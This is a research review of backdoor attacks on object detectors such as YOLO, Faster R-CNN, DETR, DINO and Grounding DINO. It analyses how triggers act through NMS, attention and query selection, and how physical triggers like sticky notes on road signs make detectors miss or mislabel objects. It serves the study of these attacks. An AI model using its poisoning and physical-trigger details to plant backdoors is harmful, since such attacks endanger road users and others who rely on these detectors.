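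Every COCO success rate is a multiple of 1/65, so the test probably had 65 cases. If so, the gap between YOLOv8 and YOLOv12 on misclassification is four cases, too few to rank the detectors.

The victim's AP fell sharply only when the attacker added boxes of the victim's class, which suggests that those boxes were not perfectly hidden. Overall mAP fell by 0.6 points or less, so a user who checked each class separately would be more likely to notice the drop.

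A machine-written summary of *Phantom* on the website Paper Notes also gives misclassification rates on COCO of 97% for YOLOv5 and 63% for Faster R-CNN. If those figures are right, the two-stage detector, Faster R-CNN, was harder to attack. This may be because it runs NMS twice, and the first round, on proposals without classes, could delete the hidden box's proposal before it reaches the classifier.

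### Is NMS really responsible?

The mechanism in the example requires class-agnostic NMS. If NMS treats each class separately, as it usually does, a "person" box cannot suppress a "sheep" box, and the hidden "dog" would appear on every ordinary sheep. The attack could still work if the network learned during training to lower the sheep's score when a person overlaps it, but that would be a conventional backdoor inside the network.

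The activation maps in the supplement give some support to the NMS explanation. In the disappearance version, the region that responds to the sheep is about the same as in a clean detector, so the network may still recognise the animal. Huo and colleagues also say that the attack works with Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, but they give no figures. In the example, the common linear form of Soft-NMS would reduce the sheep's score to 0.90 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.36. A detector that reports boxes above 0.25 would still show the sheep, so if the sheep disappeared anyway, something other than NMS must have lowered its score.

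The box sizes raise a similar doubt about the outdoor examples. If a pedestrian's box of 100 × 200 pixels is in front of a car's box of 400 × 180, their IoU is at most 0.24, too low for ordinary NMS to remove either box. The boxes would have to be closer in size for NMS to remove one, for example because the car is farther away. However, Huo and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is very sensitive to the trigger's size and position, as we would expect if NMS is responsible.

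Saving the candidate boxes before NMS would show whether NMS removed the sheep, which it did if "sheep" still scores 0.90 in those boxes but is missing from the output. For the disappearance version, the test should also include a clean detector, because class-agnostic NMS also drops the sheep from a clean detector's output whenever an overlapping person scores higher. The supplement reports no ASR for clean detectors.

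An attack based on two interacting objects doesn't need NMS. The umbrella trigger in *CIS-BA* requires the top of the person's box to fall within the umbrella's height and both sides to fall within its width. If an umbrella's box is 160 pixels wide and 60 high and covers the top 30 pixels of our pedestrian, the IoU is 0.11, so even class-agnostic NMS would keep both boxes. When YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 missed people under umbrellas, the networks themselves had probably learned to give those people low scores.

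### Detectors without NMS

Huo and colleagues say that Phantom currently doesn't work on detectors without NMS, such as DETR. This makes sense because DETR outputs a detection for every query whose score is high enough. With sheep at 0.90 and dog at 0.70, both would appear in the output whether or not a person stood in front, so the backdoor would be visible on ordinary photographs.

The supplement also reports that the attack performed consistently on "a transformer-based detector", without naming it. The two statements are compatible if that detector used NMS, as some detectors with a transformer backbone and a conventional detection head do. The result is therefore not evidence about DETR or DINO. YOLOv10's one-to-one head should resist the hidden-box mechanism for the same reason as DETR, even though YOLOv10 is a one-stage detector.

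An attacker could still use overlapping objects as a trigger for these designs by training the network to suppress the victim's detection directly, much as *CIS-BA* did with YOLO. DETR's queries already exchange information to remove duplicate detections, and the network could plausibly learn this suppression in the same exchange, but neither attack was tested on DETR.

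## Where a trigger acts in transformer detectors

DETR has neither a region proposal network nor non-maximum suppression, so a trigger has to act in its backbone, its encoder or its object queries. Backdoor studies of DETR mostly report how often the attack succeeds, not what happens inside the network. Much of what follows about these components is therefore inferred from how a clean DETR works or from other kinds of attack.

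### From the backbone to "no object"

Suppose a 640 × 640 pixel image has a 50 × 50 pixel trigger in its top left corner. DETR's convolutional backbone reduces the image to a grid of 400 positions, one for each 32 × 32 block of pixels. The trigger overlaps four of these blocks. Each position also reflects a wide area around its block, so the trigger has a weaker effect on other positions too.

The encoder then updates every position with a weighted average over all 400:

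oₜ = Σₛ Aₜₛ vₛ

Here vₛ is the information held at position s, and Aₜₛ is the weight that position t gives it. The weights for each t come from a softmax over matching scores and add up to one. If all the scores are equal, the trigger's four positions together get 1% of the weight. If training raises their scores by 5, they get

4e⁵ / (4e⁵ + 396) ≈ 60%

and a pedestrian on the far side of the image now takes in more from the trigger than from everything else. The design allows this, but the backdoor studies don't report the weights in a poisoned DETR, so it remains conjecture that training produces such a pattern.

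In the decoder, the object queries attend to the encoder's output. Carion and colleagues found that this attention is fairly local and concentrates on the extremities of an object, such as heads and legs. The bear on a trigger T-shirt is on the chest, so a query may get information about the bear indirectly, from positions at the head and feet that took it in during the encoder stage. Or a poisoned decoder may learn to attend to the chest. The attention maps come from clean models, so they don't show which of these happens.

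A disappearance attack might lower the "person" score of the pedestrian's query from 0.95 to 0.08 and raise its "no object" score to 0.90. Whether this counts as a disappearance depends on how the evaluation handles "no object" results. Carion and colleagues replaced each one with the next most likely class and its score, which improved average precision by 2 points. Under that rule, the pedestrian stays in the output as a "person" with a score of 0.08. A car that ignores detections scoring below 0.5 would still miss the pedestrian.

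A researcher could locate the trigger's effect by running the same photograph with and without the trigger, saving the encoder's output each time, and then copying the clean features for the pedestrian's positions into the triggered run. If the detection comes back, the trigger had acted by changing those features. If it doesn't, the trigger must be reaching the queries from elsewhere in the image.

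### How DINO chooses its queries

In the original DETR, the queries are the same for every image. *DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds a step that scores the positions in the encoder's output and uses the highest-scoring ones to set the queries' starting boxes, which is more like Faster R-CNN. Work on an earlier detector called this variant "two-stage", and *DINO* renamed it "query selection" to avoid confusion with classical two-stage detectors.

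A trigger could in principle hide a pedestrian from DINO by pushing the positions on the pedestrian too far down the ranking to be selected. The same attack could work on a region proposal network, but it looks harder in DINO. With feature maps at 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels per position, a 640 × 640 image has 8,500 positions, of which DINO keeps the 900 ranked highest. About 415 positions fall on a pedestrian of 100 × 200 pixels. Most photographs contain only a handful of objects, so the last of the 900 places go to positions with low scores, and the trigger would have to push nearly all 415 below those. Even then, the decoder refines the boxes layer by layer, so a query that starts nearby could move onto the pedestrian.

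The selected positions set only where a query starts. The query's initial content is the same for every image, because Zhang and colleagues worried that a raw encoder feature might cover several objects or only part of one. The trigger's features can therefore enter a query only after selection, through attention.

All of this is conjecture for backdoors, but it would be easy to test. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding query selection to an otherwise similar detector raised its average precision from 44.9 to 46.5, so the detector is still good without it. Training both versions on the same poisoned images would show whether query selection makes disappearance attacks easier.

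### What attacks on attention have measured

The best measurements of attention under attack come from adversarial examples rather than backdoors. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) made DETR miss objects by placing an optimised patch near the top left corner of the image. The patch lowered mAP further when it was also optimised to draw attention in the first encoder layer. A small patch in a corner can therefore disrupt detections elsewhere in the image, even in an unmodified DETR. A backdoor could use the same route, but the model would have to learn the response to its trigger during training.

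DINO doesn't have quite the same weakness because it uses deformable attention, in which each position reads only a few sampled points instead of the whole image. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corrupting Attention* that the positions then have no point in common, so a single patch can't capture them all. This protection is incomplete. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023), patches that redirect the sampling reduced the average precision of Deformable DETR, whose attention mechanism DINO uses, to 0%.

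Jayasundara and colleagues attacked the attention weights by changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Four versions of the attack aimed to spread an object's attention evenly, reverse its ranking, shuffle it, or move its peak to the least relevant position. Each version cut DETR's mAP from 42.1 to below 3. The attack also cut a large DINO model's mAP from 56.8 to 1.44, and they conclude that the weakness lies in attention.

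That conclusion is slightly too strong, because changing the pixels also changes the backbone's features. When Carion and colleagues trained a DETR with no encoder layers, it lost only 3.9 points. The two results don't contradict each other, because a network can adapt to a missing encoder during training but not to one corrupted afterwards. Still, damage to the backbone's features could account for part of the collapse.

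There is little backdoor evidence on whether a trigger can affect DINO's detection of a distant object. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, DINO readily learned to miss objects with a blue square on them. Because the square lay on the target object, the detector didn't need long-range attention to connect the two.

### A trigger that works in one corner

A trigger's success can depend on its position in the image, even though global attention lets every position attend to every other. *DETOUR* contains the most direct test. The attack put a 50-pixel patch in the top left-hand corner of the training images and relabelled every object as "person". At test time, the attack success rate (ASR) was 85% with the patch in that corner, but averaged 4.5% across a 12 × 12 grid of positions spaced 50 pixels apart.

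The 85% figure supports the claim that a trigger can affect objects far away from it, since most of the relabelled objects were not in the corner. But the detector does not recognise the trigger in every position, as the 4.5% figure shows. Attention gives the trigger's features a path to the rest of the image, but the network still has to learn to use those features, and it learned to do so for only one position.

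Deep convolutional networks, like transformers, can evidently carry a trigger's signal to distant objects. Chan and colleagues' global attack, which also used one trigger in a corner, relabelled most objects in PASCAL VOC images on both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

It is less clear why the position matters so much. DETR adds a code for each position to the features before every attention layer, so the encoder receives different features for a patch in the corner than for the same patch in the middle. The edge of the image also affects nearby convolutional features. Either effect could let the network learn to respond to the pattern only in a particular corner. Carion and colleagues lost only 1.3 points when they left the position codes out of the encoder, so poisoning a DETR built that way would be a reasonable test of the first explanation.

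*DETOUR* calls the trigger's effect at neighbouring positions the "trigger radiating effect". The average ASR was about 83% in a small area by the corner, and the paper describes this as location-agnostic activation. But according to the figure's caption, that area was only about 30 pixels across. DETR's positions are 32 pixels apart, so the patch hardly left the part of the feature map where it had been during training. The result shows that the trigger needn't line up exactly with DETR's grid, but not that it works across the image.

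Patch size also mattered. A patch that reached 87% at its training size of 50 pixels fell to about 70% at 100 pixels and below 10% at 10 pixels.

### Training at two positions

The researchers then alternated the patch between two positions during training. In the same setting, the average over the grid rose from 5.9% for a single corner to between 17% and 47%, depending on the pair. They call this synergy because the gain is more than double. Positions far from both training positions still worked less well.

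Some of the gain may come from geometry, because a patch in the corner can spread its effect in only a quarter of the directions open to a patch in the middle. If one corner gives 5.9%, one position well inside the image might give four times as much, and two such positions eight times as much, or about 47%, without any synergy. One of the four pairs had both positions inside the image. By the same reasoning, two opposite corners should give about 12%, which is less than the lowest figure reported, so geometry probably isn't the whole explanation. Training with a single position in the middle of the image would have been a better baseline.

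DETR can learn to respond to a trigger in many positions, but the attacker has to train it to do so. The two-position results fit a network that generalises outwards from the positions where the trigger appeared in training.

### The mug

The full attack teaches this with a mug photographed from several angles as the trigger. The attacker controls training and varies the mug's view, size and position across the poisoned images. The poisoned share is 30% for misclassification and 70% for disappearance. The table compares success rates, in per cent, for the mug and for a patch that stayed in the corner during training, both at 50 pixels.

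| Goal | Patch, in the corner | Patch, grid average | Mug, in the corner | Mug, grid average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel every object "person" | 85.2 | 4.5 | 84.7 | 82.6 |
| Shift every label to the next class | 84.8 | 7.3 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Remove one class | 99.6 | 9.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Remove every object | 96.7 | 16.2 | 97.7 | 90.6 |
| Invent objects of one class | 100 | 27.4 | 100 | 99.6 |
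| Invent objects of any class | 100 | 58.3 | 99.7 | 96.9 |

The mug's grid average over the six goals was 91%, and 87% at 70 pixels. Varying the position probably made the difference, but the experiment also changed the view, the size and the trigger itself. A plain patch in random positions might work as well.

Some of the success rates rest on lenient criteria. By the definition in the appendix, a misclassification attack succeeds on an image if even one object gets the wrong label. An attack meant to invent objects of any class succeeds if one box matches no real object, but a clean detector produces such boxes too. This may explain the corner patch's apparent 58% average success rate for that goal. No rate is given for a clean detector, so the baseline can't be subtracted.

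A high grid average can also come from a detector that mislabels clean images. When the researchers added a very faint trigger instead of pasting an opaque one, the attack seemed to work almost everywhere, but the share of correct labels on clean images dropped from above 90% to between 40% and 60%. The network couldn't pick out the faint pattern, so it learned to label many things "person" whether or not the trigger was present. The mug attack didn't have this problem. It lowered mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 by about 2 points or less for five of the goals, and by 8 points for objects of any class.

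The paper gives COCO as the dataset for these results, but several details fit PASCAL VOC better. The clean DETR reaches an mAP of 53.8 after 20 epochs, whereas Carion and colleagues got 42.0 on COCO after 500. The examples use VOC's class names, such as "aeroplane" and "motorbike". Ten epochs took 764 seconds on one graphics card, which would be about 1,500 images a second with COCO's 118,000 training images. If the dataset was VOC, the attack involved 20 classes instead of COCO's 80.

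*DETOUR* doesn't show whether DETR is more susceptible than other designs. According to the text, the analysis also covers convolutional networks, but every result is for DETR. A YOLO model trained with a mug trigger in random positions might also respond to it anywhere in the image, since convolution applies the same weights at every location.

The researchers photographed a real mug and pasted the pictures into dataset images for both training and testing, so the tests didn't use camera shots of the mug in a real scene. They don't mention reserving any views of the mug for testing, so the results may not apply to angles the detector hasn't seen.

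### One trigger spread over the whole image

Lu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *AnywhereDoor*, built a backdoor that lets the attacker choose the goal at test time, such as removing all buses or relabelling people as cars. A small generator network produces a different 30 × 30 pixel pattern for each goal, and the attack tiles the pattern over the entire image, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range. Despite the attack's name, the experiment doesn't test whether a trigger confined to one part of the image works at any position, because the pattern always covers the whole image.

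It is more useful as a comparison of detectors. The attacker controls training, poisons half of every batch, and trains the generator together with the detector. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Goal | Faster R-CNN, VOC | DETR, VOC | YOLOv3, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | DETR, COCO | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every object | 97.5 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 94.9 | 96.5 |
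| Remove one class | 86.2 | 91.1 | 97.5 | 54.1 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| Relabel every object | 97.8 | 99.6 | 95.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 79.6 |
| Relabel one class as another | 80.6 | 83.0 | 52.2 | 58.0 | 59.6 | 31.4 |
| Invent objects | 88.8 | 98.3 | 50.7 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 49.0 |

Faster R-CNN and DETR are within 5 points of each other in every test except attacks that make the detector report nonexistent objects on VOC. When the attack removes objects, all three detectors are close on COCO, and YOLOv3 is the easiest to attack on VOC. So when the attacker can shape both the trigger and the training, using DETR's attention and queries instead of Faster R-CNN's proposals makes little difference to susceptibility. BadDet+, which adds a penalty to the training loss, gave similar results for DINO.

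YOLOv3 was clearly harder to attack when the goal was to relabel one class or invent objects. Lu and colleagues attribute this to its structure. NMS can't be the reason, since Faster R-CNN uses it too. The training recipe could also explain the difference. Both detectors used the same kind of optimiser, but the learning rate was 0.02 for Faster R-CNN and 0.0001 for YOLOv3, so YOLOv3 may have moved less far from its clean starting weights. It also lost the least clean mAP of the three detectors, which is consistent with this explanation.

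Another experiment hints at a role for the backbone. Lu and colleagues took a generator trained with one detector, froze it, and trained a different detector to respond to its patterns. Swapping generators between Faster R-CNN and DETR had little effect, but YOLOv3 did worse with a generator from either of them. In these tests, Faster R-CNN and DETR both had a ResNet-50 backbone, while YOLOv3 had DarkNet-53. We'd expect this result if the patterns suit the backbone more than the layers after it. But the low learning rate could also explain it, and telling these explanations apart would require testing a YOLO model with a ResNet-50 backbone.

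The study's heatmaps show the detector focusing on the wrong parts of the image when the trigger is present. Faster R-CNN is the default model for these analyses, so the maps are probably not evidence about attention in DETR.

Lu and colleagues shrank the COCO images to 500 × 300 pixels, and their clean DETR scored only 25.2. A stronger DETR might respond differently.

### Backdoors in open-vocabulary detectors

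An open-vocabulary detector takes class names as text along with the image, so a user can ask for "ambulance" or "jellyfish" without retraining it. Grounding DINO, one of the best known, extends DINO in this way. It compares each object query with the text of each class name and uses the similarity as the score for that class.

Users often adapt such a model to their own images by prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains a few extra input vectors. Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, assume that a user hands this job to a dishonest contractor. Their attack, TrAP, trains four things:

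- 50 extra vectors in each layer of the image encoder
- four extra vectors in front of each class name
- a small network that adjusts the text vectors to suit the image
- the trigger patch itself, which sits in the middle of the object

The prompts and the small network together have about 0.2 million parameters. The original image and text encoders, the query selection and the decoder stay frozen. The patch starts at a fifth of the object's width and height and shrinks to a tenth for the last five of 15 epochs, because a small patch is hard to learn from at first.

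The table shows results for Grounding DINO on six small datasets. The last two columns give mAP for misclassification and the target class's average precision for disappearance, first on clean images and then on triggered ones.

| Dataset | Evaluation images | Misclassification ASR, per cent | Misclassification: mAP | Disappearance: target AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 250 | 79 | 64.9 → 15.2 | 83.5 → 6.8 |
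| Aquarium | 127 | 88 | 48.0 → 17.3 | 51.4 → 3.6 |
| Aerial drone | 15 | 83 | 46.0 → 9.6 | 39.8 → 35.2 |
| Shellfish | 116 | 75 | 58.5 → 16.5 | 58.4 → 6.9 |
| Thermal | 41 | 92 | 78.2 → 55.0 | 63.9 → 24.6 |
| Mushrooms | 5 | 100 | 90.2 → 82.3 | 80.4 → 26.3 |

On every dataset, clean mAP was higher after tuning than before, so the user would get the improvement they wanted. On GLIP, another open-vocabulary detector, misclassification rates were 84% to 100% in the main results.

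The mushroom result shouldn't count as evidence. It comes from only five images, and mAP barely fell, so the detector mostly kept the correct labels alongside the false ones. In the example that Raj and Arora show, the detector gives the wrong label even without the trigger.

For disappearance, they report an ASR of 100% on five datasets and 90% on the sixth, but they warn that these figures can mislead. Tuning only the text vectors also gave an ASR of 100% on Vehicles, even though the trigger had no effect and the target class's average precision was 78.6 with or without it. The ASR counts any object that scores below 0.5 as missing, and the tuned detector can score buses below 0.5 on clean images too. Average precision stayed high because it depends on the order of the scores, not their level.

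### Which parts of Grounding DINO can hold the backdoor

TrAP gives better evidence of where a trigger acts than the attacks on DETR do, because so much of the model stays frozen. For misclassification on Vehicles, tuning only the text vectors gave an ASR of 8%, tuning only the image vectors gave 64%, and tuning both gave 79%. The image vectors are in the backbone, before the layers that combine image and text. A backdoor in a transformer detector therefore doesn't need any change to the query selection or the decoder.

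Other parts of the detector can learn the trigger too. Raj and Arora reached 67% by fine-tuning just the layers that combine image and text, and 74% when they also fine-tuned the query selection and the decoder. On GLIP, text-only tuning reached 77% on Vehicles, so tuning the image side isn't always necessary.

The learned trigger complicates these comparisons. TrAP optimises the patch through a mostly frozen network, as one would an adversarial patch, so some of the attack's success may come from a patch that the original model would already classify as a bus. With a plain checkerboard as the trigger, the ASR on Vehicles was 48% instead of 79%. The model can evidently learn an unoptimised pattern through the prompts, but optimising the patch seems to account for a good part of the ASR. Testing the optimised patch on objects with an unmodified Grounding DINO would show how much of the effect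 comes from the patch alone.

The attack's success also depends on the wording of the class list. Changing "Bus" to "Buses" left the ASR at 71%, but changing it to "A Bus" cut it to 4%. The false label apparently depends on a match between the triggered features and one particular piece of text. But with "A Bus", mAP on triggered images rose only from 15 to 29, compared with 63 on clean images, so many objects that were no longer labelled as buses still weren't detected properly.

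## From pasted triggers to real objects in front of a camera

*DETOUR* photographed a real mug but pasted it into other pictures, and most attacks on detectors also add their triggers with image-editing software. Editing lets a researcher put the same trigger on thousands of objects with little effort. But a pasted blue square has the same colour, sharp edges and frontal view every time, whereas a blue note on a road sign may be tilted, shaded, blurred or only a few pixels wide.

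### What a camera changes

Qian and colleagues tested some of these changes one at a time on YOLOv5. They built 3D scenes of people wearing a T-shirt with a face printed on it, which was the trigger for a disappearance attack. They compared an ordinary backdoor with one produced by their own method, "malicious adversarial training". This method computes image noise that makes the backdoored detector find the person again despite the trigger, then trains the detector to miss the person even with that noise present. The table shows how often each detector missed the wearer, in per cent.

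| Condition | Ordinary backdoor | Noise-trained backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of 2, 7 and 12 metres | 92, 17, 13 | 100, 83, 79 |
| Turned by 0°, 30° and 60° | 92, 21, 4 | 100, 75, 29 |
| Indoor light: dim, medium, bright | 4, 79, 8 | 88, 96, 58 |
| Outdoor light: dim, medium, bright | 100, 75, 33 | 100, 83, 67 |

All the rates are multiples of 1/24, so each probably comes from 24 test images. At 12 metres, a clean YOLOv5 missed 8% of the wearers, so the ordinary backdoor's 13% amounts to one more missed image.

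*Detector Collapse* (2024) describes filming a physical trigger from 1 to 5 metres away and at angles from 15° to 165°. Backdoors with a fixed trigger pattern succeeded significantly less often as the distance and angle changed. The researchers then used an image generator to make many slightly different versions of the trigger for training, and activated the backdoor with a real basketball.

Poor lighting can also make a disappearance attack look more successful than it is, because the detector may miss the object even without the trigger. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), a paper on adversarial patches, points out that over- and underexposure affect how well YOLO detects objects.

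Folds in clothing can hide or distort part of a printed pattern. Road signs are flat, but their shapes vary, so a pasted square of fixed size can extend past the edge. The detector then trains on images that no real sticker could produce. *FIGhost* (2025), which describes an attack with fluorescent ink, addresses this by photographing real triggers and fitting each one inside the sign before pasting it.

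### Distance and the feature map

A detector's feature map has one position for every few pixels of the image, and the spacing between positions is its stride. Most current detectors use a feature pyramid, a set of maps with different strides. They detect small objects on the fine, small-stride maps and large objects on the coarse ones, so they detect a sign on coarser maps as a car approaches it.

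The common PyTorch version of Faster R-CNN chooses a feature map for each proposal based on the proposal's size. Suppose a trigger is a tenth as wide as the object it is on. The table compares the trigger's width on the feature map in Faster R-CNN and in the original DETR, which has a single map with a stride of 32.

| Object width, pixels | Trigger width, pixels | Faster R-CNN stride | Trigger width in Faster R-CNN, positions | Trigger width in DETR, positions |
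|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 5.6 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| 112 | 11.2 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 224 | 22.4 | 16 | 1.4 | 0.70 |

The pyramid keeps the trigger 1.4 positions wide at all three sizes. Faster R-CNN's second stage also resamples every proposal to a 7 × 7 grid, so the trigger takes up the same share of that grid at any distance. In DETR, a distant trigger is a quarter as wide as a near one and shares its position with more of the surroundings. The early layers of DETR's backbone work at a finer resolution and can still pass on some information about a small trigger, but the backdoor is likely to depend more on distance in DETR.

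DINO largely avoids this problem because its finest feature map has a stride of 8, the same as in FCOS and YOLOv5. Camera resolution still limits all of these detectors, since a feature pyramid cannot recover detail that the camera did not capture.

A trigger made of two objects may need a coarse grid instead. When YOLOv3 learned to respond to a person under an umbrella, *CIS-BA* found the response in the model's 40 × 40 grid but not in its 80 × 80 grid. The paper suggests that the finer cells cover too little of the image to contain both objects. Another possible explanation is that YOLOv3 assigns large people to the coarser grids anyway, so the fine grid would respond little to them with or without a trigger.

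The umbrella attack also avoids the step from pasted to real triggers, since the poisoned images were ordinary photographs of people with umbrellas. YOLOv8 still missed the person in 96% of frames, both when they made a full turn and when they stood 1 to 17 metres away. The attack is imprecise, though. In one video, a backdoor that relabelled people as stop signs also did so in 11% of the frames where the umbrella was outside the intended position.

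### Sticky notes on road signs

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran the main real-world test on road signs in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. They attacked several detector designs and concluded that the usual method, poisoning the training data with pasted triggers, works on classifiers but does not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors.

Doan and colleagues released 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames. They filmed signs with a phone on the dashboard of a car travelling at 30 to 80 km/h, from 10 to 60 metres away, in direct sun and in shade. The triggers on the signs were a blue Post-it note and a flower sticker. For a second task, they flew a drone 20 metres above moving cars that had a target or a coloured sticker on the roof.

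These triggers are small in the frame. If the phone's lens covers 70° from side to side, a 76 mm note in a frame 3,840 pixels wide is roughly 21 pixels wide at 10 metres and 3.5 pixels at 60 metres. The standard PyTorch Faster R-CNN shrinks such a frame to 1,333 pixels across, which reduces the note to about 7 pixels at 10 metres and 1.2 pixels, little more than a blue dot, at 60 metres.

Morph, the attack that pastes extra objects into a scene, comes from the same study. It uses a curated collection of images of real triggers, so the training images are closer to what a camera will record. Doan and colleagues called the attack remarkably successful. In their demonstrations, the note makes the detector classify eight kinds of sign, including "stop" and "give way", as a 110 km/h speed limit. Another set of their videos shows the detector missing six kinds of sign.

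### BadDet+ on the photographed signs

In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues used the sign images from this work to test detectors trained only on pasted blue squares. They trained a separate model for each of three layouts, with the square high on the sign, low on it, or in both places, and tested each model on photographs with the same layout. The table gives average percentages for BadDet+, their attack in which the attacker controls training.

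| Detector | Disappearance ASR, pasted | Disappearance ASR, photographed | Misclassification ASR, pasted | Misclassification ASR, photographed | Misclassification TDR, pasted | Misclassification TDR, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 94 | 60 | 96 | 85 | 7 | 44 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95 | 62 | 98 | 90 | 4 | 27 |
| YOLOv5 | 93 | 66 | 92 | 68 | 8 | 31 |
| DINO | 98 | 85 | 96 | 82 | 2 | 19 |

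With pasted squares as triggers, the four detectors' attack success rates (ASR) for disappearance were within 5 points of each other. On photographs of real trigger objects, DINO's ASR was almost 20 points above the next highest. Feature map resolution does not explain this gap, because Faster R-CNN has the finest map and its ASR fell 33 points, while DINO's fell 13.

Ordinary misses do not explain DINO's lead either. Dunnett and colleagues do not report how often clean detectors miss signs in these photographs, but the miss rate after the least successful attack on each detector is a rough upper limit: 5% for DINO, under 1% for Faster R-CNN, 12% for FCOS and 20% for YOLOv5. Subtracting ordinary misses would therefore probably widen the gap between DINO and the two one-stage detectors, FCOS and YOLOv5.

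Different score thresholds could still account for some of it. They matter more here than in the pasted tests because a real note should more often lower a sign's score only partly.

Faster R-CNN had the highest ASR for misclassification, at 90% against 82% for DINO, but it also kept the correct label on more signs, 27% against 19%. An attacker wants the detector to give the false label without the correct one, and these rates only set limits on how often that happened. Faster R-CNN gave only the false label on at least 90 − 27 = 63% of signs and at most 100 − 27 = 73%. For DINO, the limits are 63% and 81%. The data therefore do not show which detector is easier to fool in this way.

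The misclassification attack is also less robust to the camera than it looks, because in photographs the note often still produced the false label but no longer suppressed the true one. The attack removed the true class from 56% of signs on FCOS, 73% on Faster R-CNN, 69% on YOLOv5 and 81% on DINO. These figures are within 4 points of the disappearance results, except on Faster R-CNN.

### Without control of training

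DINO was also the only detector on which deleting boxes from the training labels worked well with a real note. This attack's ASR on photographs was 70% for DINO, 36% for YOLOv5, 15% for FCOS and 0.5% for Faster R-CNN. An attacker who could only poison DINO's data would therefore do better than one who controlled the entire training of any of the other three.

Plain relabelling also transferred better than Doan and colleagues' conclusion suggests. With squares pasted into the training images, the attacker's label appeared on 80% of photographed signs for FCOS and DINO, 82% for YOLOv5 and 94% for Faster R-CNN. The correct label remained on only 22% of signs for YOLOv5 and DINO, but on 99% for Faster R-CNN, where the attack added a false label and almost never removed the correct one. The disagreement may partly be because Dunnett and colleagues scaled the square to each sign and trained on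 the same layout they tested.

### Random positions

Because an attacker may not know exactly where the sticker will end up, Dunnett and colleagues also trained BadDet+ with squares at random positions on each sign. The tests with pasted triggers used random positions too, but the photographs showed only the three fixed layouts.

| Detector | Disappearance ASR, pasted | Disappearance ASR, photographed | Misclassification ASR, photographed | Misclassification TDR, photographed |
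|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 84 | 62 | 81 | 40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89 | 63 | 86 | 29 |
| YOLOv5 | 87 | 69 | 67 | 35 |
| DINO | 92 | 77 | 81 | 19 |

Training with random positions instead of the matching layout raised the disappearance ASR on photographs by 1 to 3 points for three detectors and lowered it by 8 points for DINO. DINO still had the highest rate, but its lead over YOLOv5 shrank from almost 20 points to 8. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of these changes, because the fixed-position results average three models while each random-position result comes from one.

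Dunnett and colleagues argue that a backdoor trained this way should work at any position and size, because convolutional features respond in much the same way wherever a pattern appears. The results support this for position, since an attacker loses little by not knowing the layout. The results also suggest that position is not the main obstacle, because varying it in training should otherwise have recovered more of the 27 to 34 points that the other three detectors lost.

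### One set of signs and one blue square

The pasted tests used street photographs from the same collection as the training data, while the photographed tests used a different camera, different roads and different signs. These differences alone could weaken a detector's response to the trigger, so the drop from the pasted to the photographed results can't be attributed entirely to the use of a real trigger.

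Doan and colleagues also filmed signs without triggers, and pasting blue squares into those videos would allow a cleaner comparison. If the ASR stayed near 95%, the real note would explain the drop. If it fell to about 60%, the change of scene would explain it. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark for adversarial patches with over 14,000 road signs, adjusts the geometry and lighting of each patch to match the sign. Researchers could apply these adjustments to the pasted square one at a time to see which of them weaken the backdoor.

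The blue square is an unusually simple trigger. It has no detail to lose when it is small or blurred, and the sign holds it flat and roughly facing the road, so a printed shirt would probably transfer less well. But blue was often the weakest of the five triggers Dunnett and colleagues tried on pasted signs, so another colour might do better on real ones. They did not test the other colours on photographs, and they did not use the flower sticker.

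The 44 videos cover two tasks, several triggers and scenes without a trigger, so the blue-note results come from fewer drives. As in the T-shirt videos, neighbouring frames are very similar. A few difficult signs could change the ranking of detectors that are only 2 or 3 points apart, though DINO's lead is less likely to be due to chance.

An average over frames also hides the distance at which the detector misses the sign, which matters most for a car. At 80 km/h, the drive from 60 metres to 10 metres takes 2.25 seconds, or about 67 frames at 30 frames per second. With an ASR of 60%, FCOS would still detect the sign in about 27 of them, and with 85%, DINO would detect it in about ten. A car that acts on a few detections might stop in either case, unless the misses come mostly at close range, where the note appears largest. Reporting ASR by distance would show whether they do.

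### Morph in the re-test

Dunnett and colleagues also ran Morph on the four detectors, using fixed layouts. Morph's results on pasted and photographed signs, in per cent, were as follows.

| Detector | Disappearance ASR, pasted | Disappearance ASR, photographed | Misclassification ASR, pasted | Misclassification ASR, photographed | Misclassification TDR, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 13 | 15 | 60 | 77 | 83 |
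| Faster R-CNN | 13 | 8 | 71 | 76 | 84 |
| YOLOv5 | 54 | 51 | 66 | 74 | 30 |
| DINO | 64 | 55 | 22 | 42 | 34 |

Morph largely worked as intended. Its disappearance ASR changed by less than 10 points between pasted and photographed signs on every detector, and its misclassification ASR was higher on photographed signs. Training on images of real triggers probably accounts for this. The attack was still weak on FCOS and Faster R-CNN, where it rarely made signs disappear and left the correct label on more than 80% of photographed signs.

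The re-test may be somewhat unfair to Morph, because Dunnett and colleagues changed its disappearance version so that signs of any class had to vanish. They also say that BadDet+ outperformed Morph on both sets of signs, but Morph had the higher ASR for misclassification on photographs with YOLOv5 (74% against 68%), and the correct label remained about equally often with both attacks.

### A printed face in real videos

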